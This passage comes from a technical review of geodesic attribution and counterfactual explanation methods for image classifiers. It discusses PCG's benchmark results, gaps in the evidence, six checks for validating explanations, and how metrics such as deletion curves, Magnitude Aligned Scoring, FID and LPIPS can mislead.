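R-FID is FID computed with the features of a robust network, and lower values mean more realistic images. REVISE changed the most labels. It also stayed closest in pixel distance, as expected, since it minimises that distance. PCG was best on both feature distances and on R-FID. On faces and leaves, its robust-feature distances were 0.22 and 0.20, compared with 2.11 and 2.03 for RSGD-C, the next-best method. The results with StyleGAN3 were nearly the same.

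PCG took 3.4 minutes per image at 512 by 512 pixels on one H100. VSGD took 1.6 minutes. RSGD took 5.7 because it solves an equation with G at every step. Doubling the steps along the PCG curve to 20 raised the time to 7.2 minutes and made the curve only slightly smoother. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a ten-step PCG curve took 7.8 minutes.

The choice of target image still affects the result. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times per input, each time with a different target image. When the inputs were cats and the targets were dogs, the counterfactuals for each cat differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do, which they call low sensitivity. But the two most different counterfactuals for the same cat were on average 0.17 apart in LPIPS, while the average distance between an input and its counterfactual was 0.24. A user who runs PCG once could therefore mistake a detail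 of the chosen dog for something the classifier requires.

### How strong is the evidence?

Zaher and colleagues measured the robust-feature distance with a robust Inception-V3 rather than the robust ResNet-50 used by PCG, to avoid evaluating PCG with the network it optimises. This measure may still share the bias of R-LPIPS, because both networks are robust and may be insensitive to the same details, such as faint texture. The standard-feature distance is more independent because it comes from an ordinary VGG-16. PCG's lead over RSGD-C is much smaller by that measure, with distances of 0.53 for PCG and 0.65 for RSGD-C.

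The feature distances are also rough for changes as large as turning a cat into a dog, because they apply the metric at the input to the whole difference between the two images, as if the network were linear. For a single feature h(x) = x², this formula gives a distance of 4 between x = 1 and x = −1, although the feature has the same value at both points. Comparing the two images' features directly would avoid the problem.

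PCG also has an advantage because it is the only method given a real image of the target class. R-FID is better for images that resemble real target-class images, so the unmodified target image would already score very well. A useful control would follow the straight latent line from the input to the target image and stop where the label changes. Another would run both phases of PCG with a metric from an ordinary network. The paper reports neither, so the improvement could come from the starting image, the two-phase search or the robust metric.

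One experiment in the appendix suggests that PCG's advantage over RSGD-C does not depend much on the details of the metric. PCG's R-FID rose to 12.2 when it used only the early and middle layers of the robust network, and was 13.8 with those of a robust vision transformer. Both are far below RSGD-C's 28.3. This may mean that even simple robust features are enough, or that the low R-FID is largely due to the starting image.

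The comparison with RSGD tests a reduced version of the method that Pegios and colleagues proposed. With StyleGAN, Zaher and colleagues had to leave out the variance term, which the original relies on to stay near the data. Pegios and colleagues say that methods for estimating the variance work only in low dimensions. Zaher and colleagues also say that the original code was not public, although Pegios and colleagues give an address for it. The results still show that pulling back pixel distance through a strong generator is not enough.

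Some numbers also differ between tables. The semantic margin measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training images of the target class than to images of other classes, in the feature space of the robust Inception-V3. PCG's average margin is 0.74 in the main results but 0.42 in the appendix, for the configuration labeled as the default. The best competing method reached 0.05, so PCG would rank first with either value, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

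The most serious gap is that nobody asked people to judge the images, even in the appendix, which adds many more pictures and measurements. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) observes that evaluations of such images have concentrated on small changes and image quality, with quality measures chosen ad hoc. Zaher and colleagues measure more than that, but their dispute with Browne and Swift is about what a change means to a person, so they cannot settle it with networks alone. Viewers who don't know the method could look at pairs of images and say what changed and whether the second image belongs to the new class.

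### What keeps the search away from adversarial examples

PCG's objective does not clearly favour explanations over attacks, because the robust metric gives faint adversarial patterns a short length. If such a pattern makes the ordinary classifier confident of the target label, the energy and the classification loss are both close to zero, so their sum is lower than for any visible change from cat to dog. If the generator can produce the pattern, the best solution in phase 2 is an adversarial example.

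PCG probably avoids such solutions because it starts from a real dog and makes small improvements for a limited number of rounds. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical, and they make their claim about distance on the condition that the search is guided. One could test the starting image's role by beginning phase 2 with a curve that ends in an adversarial example from the generator. If its endpoint stayed there, the starting image, not the metric, would be responsible for the separation.

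Most of the rival methods' failures seem to be visible. R-LPIPS, which faint noise should hardly affect, averaged between 0.53 and 0.79 for the four rivals and 0.17 for PCG. One of VSGD's faces is unnaturally long, and one of its leaves has a pointed growth. Zaher and colleagues count many such images as adversarial examples because the label changes without a convincing change of class. The robust metric penalises these distortions, since REVISE's images are the closest in pixels but among the furthest in robust features. These results are good evidence that PCG avoids bad images, but weaker evidence that its metric rules out faint attacks.

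The robust network was also trained only on changes up to a Euclidean length of 3, which is about 2/255 per coordinate for a 224 by 224 colour image. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is most trustworthy near images like those in the network's training data, and that it can become less meaningful along a curve that leaves these neighbourhoods.

### Whose features does the image show?

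The robust network measures all the changes, while the classifier that PCG explains, which is not robust, affects the search only through the labels of the waypoints and the loss at the far end. Even so, the result can show what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their collars. Phase 1 ends at a dog with a collar. In phase 2, the energy pulls both the dog's face and the collar back towards the original cat, while the loss resists only the removal of the collar. If the generator can produce a cat with a collar, the minimum is such a cat, which correctly shows that the classifier relies on the collar.

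In practice the search may stop before that. Re-anchoring moves the far end to an earlier waypoint, where both the face and the collar have partly changed, so re-anchoring doesn't separate the two changes. If some of the dog's face remains after 300 rounds, a viewer will think the classifier responds to it. Removing one change at a time from the final image and rerunning the classifier would reveal the mistake.

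The robust metric has more influence on which change the counterfactual shows when any of several changes would be enough to alter the classification. If a classifier responds to ears and also to a faint grain in the photograph, PCG is likely to show the ears rather than the grain. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a PCG image can show that a visible change is sufficient, but not that the classifier ignores everything else.

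Zaher and colleagues reply that they aim to explain ordinary classifiers and deliberately keep the classifier separate from the measure of perceptual change. They also tried explaining a robust classifier with plain latent steps. This lowered VSGD's R-FID from 39.7 to 16.6, while PCG reached 9.4 with an ordinary classifier. They conclude that PCG's behaviour comes mainly from the robust geometry, whether or not the explained classifier is robust.

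This is a reasonable defence of the images' quality, but we learn less about a classifier from a counterfactual that depends less on it. In another experiment, PCG generated counterfactuals for a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 from the same animals, and mainly changed the ears, muzzle and fur for both. Both classifiers may rely on these features, or the generator, the starting image and the robust metric may produce the same changes for almost any classifier that can tell cats from dogs.

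Someone auditing an ordinary classifier could run a standard attack on the same photograph and present the result alongside the PCG image. The PCG image would show a recognisable change that switches the label, and the attack would show how small a change can switch it.

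## Checking a geodesic explanation

A geodesic explanation can go wrong in the solver, the metric, the generator or the scores, and readers can rarely tell which from a finished heatmap or image sequence. The six checks below help to separate these causes. They are for curves that have already passed the solver tests for length, speed and convergence. They also require the code, the classifier and the waypoints, so a reader who has only a picture should ask for these.

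Most of the checks compare two versions of an explanation. For heatmaps, a simple comparison is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A useful baseline is the correlation between two runs that differ only in their random seed. If that is 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 after changing the metric is no evidence that the metric matters.

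### Check 1: swap the metric

One way to check a geodesic explanation is to run the method again with the Euclidean metric and keep everything else the same. Geodesic IG then becomes ordinary IG. Manifold IG follows a straight line in the latent space, decoded by the same VAE. FRInGe takes plain gradient steps but keeps its smoothing terms. PCG keeps its starting image and both phases, but measures the curve by Euclidean distance in the latent space.

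If the explanation hardly changes, the version that takes less computation is good enough. If it changes a lot, the metric matters, but the change doesn't show which version describes the classifier better.

The swap is best done twice, once with shared settings and once with each version tuned separately, because an advantage that appears only after tuning one version may come from the tuning. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned their plain and Fisher versions separately, and they acknowledge that this compares complete configurations instead of isolating the geometry.

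### Check 2: vary damping, waypoints and seed

Multiply and divide the damping by ten, double the number of waypoints, and repeat the run with at least five seeds. For PCG, also change the target image. The cause of a change in the explanation depends on what was varied:

- If it changes with the damping, it depends partly on the pixel distance that damping adds.
- If it changes with the number of waypoints, the curve or the integral along it has not converged.
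- If it changes with the seed, the solver may be choosing among several curves of about the same length. Showing one of them as "the" explanation is then misleading.

Published settings are a poor guide because they vary widely between networks. The damping that Martino and Tschiatschek selected for FRInGe ranges from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ on VGG-19 to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ on ResNet-50, and their cap on the Euclidean length of each step ranges from 0.61 on ResNet-18 to 24.18 on Inception-v3. In their tests, the cap and the smoothing strength had the largest effects on a summary score. Two very different maps can have the same score, so it is better to compare the maps themselves.

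They also added slight noise to the images and recorded the largest change in the map. FRInGe's maps were more stable than IG's on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but less stable on the other four networks.

### Check 3: compare the totals and the endpoints

The first check is to compare the sum of the attribution scores with the change in output between the path's actual first and last images. The second is to compare those two images with the ones the explanation is supposed to be about. For Manifold IG and PCG, the second check means running the classifier on the original photograph and on the generator's reconstruction of it. For FRInGe, it means checking how far the last prediction is from uniform.

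One gap can be small while the other is large. For example, FRInGe's Euclidean cap made the sum more accurate but left the predictions further from their waypoints. When the sum is right but the endpoint is wrong, the scores correctly explain a different change from the one intended. In one of Martino and Tschiatschek's examples, a version of FRInGe without step smoothing changed the image in a concentrated, orderly way but raised the entropy of the prediction by only about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is uniform. That path therefore explains almost none of the intended change.

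If the error in the sum of the scores shrinks as points are added, it comes from coarse integration. An error that doesn't shrink suggests a programming mistake, such as using the wrong displacement. A correct sum does not prove that the individual scores are right, because an error of +5 in one pixel can cancel an error of −5 in another. If such errors come from the integration, doubling the number of points and comparing the scores pixel by pixel will reveal them.

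### Check 4: randomise the weights

One way to check a geodesic explanation is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. Adebayo and others proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that the weights contain what the model has learned, so a useful explanation must depend on them. They randomised all the weights at once, layer by layer in sequence, or in only one layer at a time. If the explanation stays the same, it comes from the image, the generator or a metric taken from another network.

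*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports an earlier finding that guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave maps that did not depend on the network's weights. IG did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), where the rank correlation between its maps before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

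A geodesic method uses the classifier both to define the metric and to supply the scores, and it helps to randomise these two copies separately. Randomising the metric's copy, as suggested earlier for image sequences, shows whether training affects the route, while randomising the scoring copy shows whether the map depends on anything besides the route. Path scores multiply a gradient by a displacement, and randomising the scoring copy scrambles only the gradient. A map of absolute scores can therefore still show the outline of the object, which is present in the displacement.

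FRInGe can pass this test too easily. An untrained classifier often gives all classes similar probabilities, so the path starts close to the uniform prediction and ends almost immediately. The map then changes simply because the path is so short. Another test, proposed by Adebayo and others, avoids this problem by training the same network on shuffled labels. Such a network can still make confident predictions, although it has learned no real connection between images and labels.

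Later work gives reasons to rely less on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the data. On tasks designed to control for this, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. The 2021 study of images and text found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised. An explanation that stays the same after randomisation is still suspect, but passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

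### Check 5: plant a known cause

We can check a geodesic explanation by training the pair of classifiers suggested earlier for testing image sequences, with a small watermark that predicts the label only in the first classifier's training data. Before computing any explanations, we paste the watermark into new photographs and remove it again, to confirm that only the first classifier responds to it. We then compute the explanation for both classifiers.

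The watermark should stand out for the first classifier and not for the second. A 20 by 20 pixel mark covers 0.8 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, so a map with 0.8 per cent of its total score on the mark does no better than a uniform map. For a counterfactual, the mark should appear or disappear as the label changes.

If a method fails to highlight the mark, replacing its parts one at a time can show why. A VAE may have erased the mark from the reconstruction, or StyleGAN may be unable to generate it. If the mark is black, IG with a black baseline gives it a score of zero. The method also fails if it highlights the mark for both classifiers, because it is then picking out what is conspicuous instead of what the classifier uses.

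*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ran a similar test on images of several objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network had to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. But this test is easy because the objects are large and separate. A faint grain across the whole image would be harder to detect, and closer to what a generator is likely to remove.

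### Check 6: use an unrelated measure

A geodesic explanation should be scored with a measure that the method does not minimise and that its developers did not tune it for. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) shows how much a method can gain by optimising for its own test. It built attribution maps by optimising the evaluation measures directly, and outperformed seven existing methods by an average of 12 per cent across 12 measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises two evaluation measures, insertion and deletion, but it reports how the maps respond to noise and to random weights as well.

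Measures with different names can still be related. Tuning FRInGe for insertion probably also improved its results on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, because that measure starts from the same kind of insertion curve and subtracts a penalty.

### A deletion curve with four features

Suppose a classifier's score is 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.6c + d, and the input is a = 1, b = 0.8, c = 0.5, d = 0.1. The score is 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives a, b, c and d the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The plain gradient gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. IG therefore deletes the features in the order b, c, a, d, and the gradient in the order d, c, b, a. The table shows the classifier's score after each deletion:

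| Map and type of deletion | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, set to 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Gradient, set to 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.550 |
| IG, lowered by 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.899 |
| Gradient, lowered by 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.854 |

Each step covers a quarter of the features, so the area in the first row is ¼ (½ × 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.375. A lower area is better. IG scores better if deleting a feature means setting it to zero, while the gradient scores better if it means lowering the feature by a fixed amount, even though the classifier and the maps are the same.

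*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. Setting pixels to zero makes gradient times input, IG and occlusion optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. The paper also compares more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, and finds that their ranking by deletion depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

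The ranking by insertion was much more stable across 11 kinds of replacement because the test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. This is worrying because insertion can then favour maps that quickly make the image look normal to the network, regardless of which pixels determine the prediction. Deletion gets 80 per cent of its score from more ordinary images. The best precaution is to use several replacements, including one unlike the images on the method's own path, since a blurred replacement may favour BlurIG.

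The sign of the scores also affects the deletion test. Martino and Tschiatschek rank pixels by their largest absolute score in any colour channel. A pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class is then deleted early, which raises the probability of that class. Hesse et al. (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, compared 23 methods and found that raw attribution values performed better than earlier work had suggested, so both raw and absolute scores are worth testing.

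### Removing a few features, or adding noise

Sufficiency is the drop in the class probability after keeping only the selected features, whereas comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting them, so a lower sufficiency value is better. Suppose a dog classifier gives a score of 0 to an image without ears, 0.5 to an image with at least one ear but no snout, and 1 to an image with at least one ear and a snout. The photograph shows two ears and a snout. Deleting one ear changes nothing, while deleting the snout lowers the score by 0.5, so comprehensiveness ranks the snout above the ear. But an ear alone gives a score of 0.5 and a snout alone gives 0, so sufficiency ranks the ear above the snout. Comprehensiveness can miss a feature when the image contains a second copy of it.

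Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the effect of random noise from the scores. When the noise is small, maps that resemble the plain gradient do well on this measure. In the four-feature example, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, infidelity is 0 for the gradient, 0.00036 for IG and 0.00066 for a map of zeros. IG has the best deletion score when deleted features are set to zero, but it has higher infidelity than the gradient because its scores describe the whole change from the baseline, not small changes around the input.

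The problem is worse where the output has levelled off. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, infidelity is perfect for a score of 0 but not for IG's correct score of 1. Including an all-zero map in every comparison shows how easy it is to get a low infidelity.

### Two measures called MAS

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) introduced Magnitude Aligned Scoring. At each step of the deletion test, the metric takes the difference between the share of the classifier's response that remains and the share of the total attribution that remains, and adds it to the curve. For insertion, it subtracts the difference.

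In the four-feature example, IG's remaining attribution is 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the same as the output, so there is no penalty and the Magnitude Aligned Score is 0.375. Adding 0.5 to all four IG scores leaves the order and the ordinary deletion score unchanged, but the remaining attribution becomes 1, 0.7, 0.43, 0.2 and 0, and the Magnitude Aligned Score worsens to 0.458.

This measure can reward concentrated maps by accident. If the probability recovers fully after restoring five per cent of the pixels, the highest-scoring map puts all its attribution on those pixels, even if others contain the same evidence. Walker and colleagues demonstrate their measure on a photograph of a warplane. Guided backpropagation scores 0.908 and a noisier variant of IG scores 0.809, although the IG variant does slightly better on ordinary insertion. They consider this ranking a success because the guided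 backpropagation map is sharper. But guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test, so a sharp map is weak evidence of a good explanation.

The Manifold Alignment Score of Zaher and colleagues, an unrelated measure with the same initials, is the share of the squared length of the change from an image to its counterfactual that lies in the tangent space at the original. A value of 1 means the whole change points along the surface of images the generator can produce there. A curved route scores lower even if it never leaves the surface. For example, moving a quarter of the way around a circle gives ½, and moving halfway around gives 0.

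The score also depends on whether the images are represented by pixels, by the features of a standard network, or by those of a robust one, and each method does well in the geometry it uses. RSGD, which uses pixel distance, does best in pixels (0.82, compared with 0.65 for PCG). PCG, which uses robust features, does best in robust features (0.91, compared with 0.21 for RSGD).

### FID and LPIPS

FID compares a whole set of counterfactuals with real images of the target class, while LPIPS compares each counterfactual with its original. If the task is to change a cat into a dog, a method could get an excellent FID by returning random photographs of dogs, or a perfect LPIPS of 0 by returning the original image.

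A faint adversarial attack on the cat also has a low LPIPS and changes the label. R-LPIPS would not reveal the attack, because a robust network hardly responds to such a small change. R-FID should reveal it, because the images' features in a robust network would still resemble those of cats, not dogs. A check therefore needs at least R-FID, one of the closeness measures, and the share of changed labels. On animals, PCG's lead over RSGD-C is much narrower in FID (8.3 against 12.7) than in R-FID. Either FID misses some faults, or the wider gap in R-FID reflects the bias of robust measures towards PCG.

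### How well do the measures agree?

Measures of attribution quality often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and others in which several popular measures correlated weakly, and the best method by one measure was often the worst by another. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also finds that insertion, deletion and retraining tests rank methods differently. It describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that can outscore leading methods.

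In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens partly because "accurately reflects the model" leaves open which changes to test and how to combine the results, not only because of measurement error. A user should therefore choose a measure that matches what the explanation claims. Deleting a region is relevant to the claim that it was necessary for the prediction, while keeping only that region is relevant to the claim that it was enough.

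One can also test the measures themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for language models by counting how often a measure ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. The watermark classifiers from check 5 make the same test possible for images. For each photograph, the measure scores one map that highlights the watermark and another that highlights something the classifier ignores. A measure that ranks the watermark map higher in only 55 of 100 cases may be no better than chance.

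### Can people use the explanation?

These measures don't test whether an explanation helps people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares them with Utility, a score for how much attribution maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Deletion, insertion and the related measure μFidelity all predicted Utility poorly. The maps helped on two of the three datasets, but on the third, ImageNet, people did no better with any method's maps than with no explanation. The regions highlighted for the two classes also looked more alike on ImageNet, which suggests that a map may show people where to look but not how the classes differ there.

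A counterfactual image could help in such cases because it shows the difference directly, but this needs testing. The results on Utility predate FRInGe and PCG, whose evaluations involved no human participants. The human studies by Bordt et al. and Berardino et al. are more closely related to the geometry, but their participants were not asked to predict a classifier's output.

A suitable experiment would show one group geodesic counterfactuals, a second group the images along a straight line in latent space, and a third group only the photographs and the classifier's predictions. All three groups would then guess the classifier's predictions for new, edited photographs. Distinguishing 70 per cent correct guesses from 60 per cent takes about 350 independent guesses per group, at a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

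### Choosing a method

A straight-line or blur-based method is enough when:

- the aim is to rank the pixels of ordinary photographs, where BlurIG did better than FRInGe on insertion and deletion at much lower cost;
- the explanation barely changes in check 1;
- the output rises steadily along the straight line, without large positive and negative scores that cancel;
- there are thousands of images to explain, or nobody has time to run the other checks.

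A geodesic may repay its cost when:

- the user needs to see a plausible sequence of images or a counterfactual, and the straight latent line produces distorted ones;
- the straight line runs along a decision boundary, and the geodesic gives scores that stay stable in checks 2 and 3;
- the space has few dimensions, or many questions use the same metric, so that a trained solver can answer them quickly;
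- a single decision matters enough to justify minutes of computation, and the method has found a planted cause of the kind the user is worried about.
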